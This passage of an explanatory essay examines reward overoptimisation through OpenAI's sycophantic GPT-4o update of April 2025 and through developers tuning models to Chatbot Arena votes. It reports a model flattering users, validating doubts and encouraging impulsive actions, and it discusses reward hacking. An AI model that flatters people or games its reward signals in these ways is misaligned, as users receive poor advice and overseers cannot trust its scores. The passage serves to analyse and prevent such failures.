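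None of these remedies guarantees that overoptimisation won't happen, and such a guarantee is hard to get. Skalse and colleagues showed, in a theoretical result summarised by Aouad and colleagues, that apart from trivial cases, a reward is safe from reward hacking across all policies only if it ranks them in the same order as true quality does. Developers therefore need to limit how far they optimise and check the results with something other than the score.

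### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

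In a first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The second account describes the training in more detail. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

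Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the combined reward for a flattering answer is 0.12 lower than for a frank one, and three changes each raise the flattering answer's relative reward by 0.05. Any one change leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.07, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.03. If the policy is trained under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the three changes make the odds of writing the flattering answer about 4.5 times as high.

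OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of test questions, generally looked good before the release, but none of the evaluations it required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

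The A/B test was a weak check on this change. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and how much people used the product. If people reward flattery in their ratings, a system trained on those ratings will also do well in a test that counts similar ones. The expert testers had a better chance of noticing the problem because they compared the behaviour with what the company wanted, whether or not users enjoyed it.

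After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to stop a release. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A later rating might show whether advice was good, which a rating given right after the conversation can't. But later ratings are harder to collect, and people may still be satisfied with bad advice if they never learn how better advice would have turned out.

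### Public votes as a target

Chatbot Arena's public votes give developers another score to optimise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test several private versions of a model there and withdraw scores they didn't want to publish. It identifies 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

Picking the highest-rated of many versions inflates its rating even without any training on the votes. If 27 versions were equally good and their measured ratings differed only through random error, the highest rating would be about two standard errors above the true value on average. With a standard error of 10 rating points, the winner would look about 20 points better than it was. In practice the versions probably differ in quality, so picking the top one may also find a version that voters do prefer. But if voters favour long or agreeable answers,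 a company can climb the ranking by choosing the version that gives the longest or most agreeable ones.

Access to the site's data can also help a company train its models for this particular test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. It finds that even limited additional data could improve performance on ArenaHard, a test set made from the site's prompts, by up to 112% in relative terms, which would raise a 20% win rate to about 42%. The paper concludes that developers are overfitting to the site instead of improving their models in general. Its estimates show that this is a serious risk, but a highly ranked model may still have other strengths.

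### How the product cases compare with the experiments

The GPT-4o update fits the pattern from the experiments quite well. OpenAI optimised a measure of what people liked, its tests missed the problem, and the released model behaved in ways the company didn't want. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as a system adapting to the quirks of the people who evaluate it without improving its answers. But OpenAI did not publish its reward scores or a measure of quality over the course of training, so outsiders can't tell whether reward scores kept rising as quality fell.

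The two settings also involve different kinds of error. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold model's labels were correct by definition, and quality fell because the smaller reward model didn't match them. At OpenAI, the thumbs-up ratings may have accurately recorded what people liked in the moment, but a reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly could still have trained a sycophantic system. A larger reward model or more ratings would help with the first kind of error but do little about the second.

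It is also hard to tell how much any particular reward signal contributed to the change in GPT-4o. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Changing the system prompt reduced much of the harm within days, so the behaviour depended on the model's instructions as well as its training. Neither account specifies how the thumbs-up signal entered the reward, or whether a separate reward model predicted it.

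To isolate the cause, OpenAI would have to retrain the update without the thumbs-up signal, change nothing else, and measure sycophancy in both versions. The company tested many of its changes separately before combining them, but says it had no test for sycophancy in its release process at the time.
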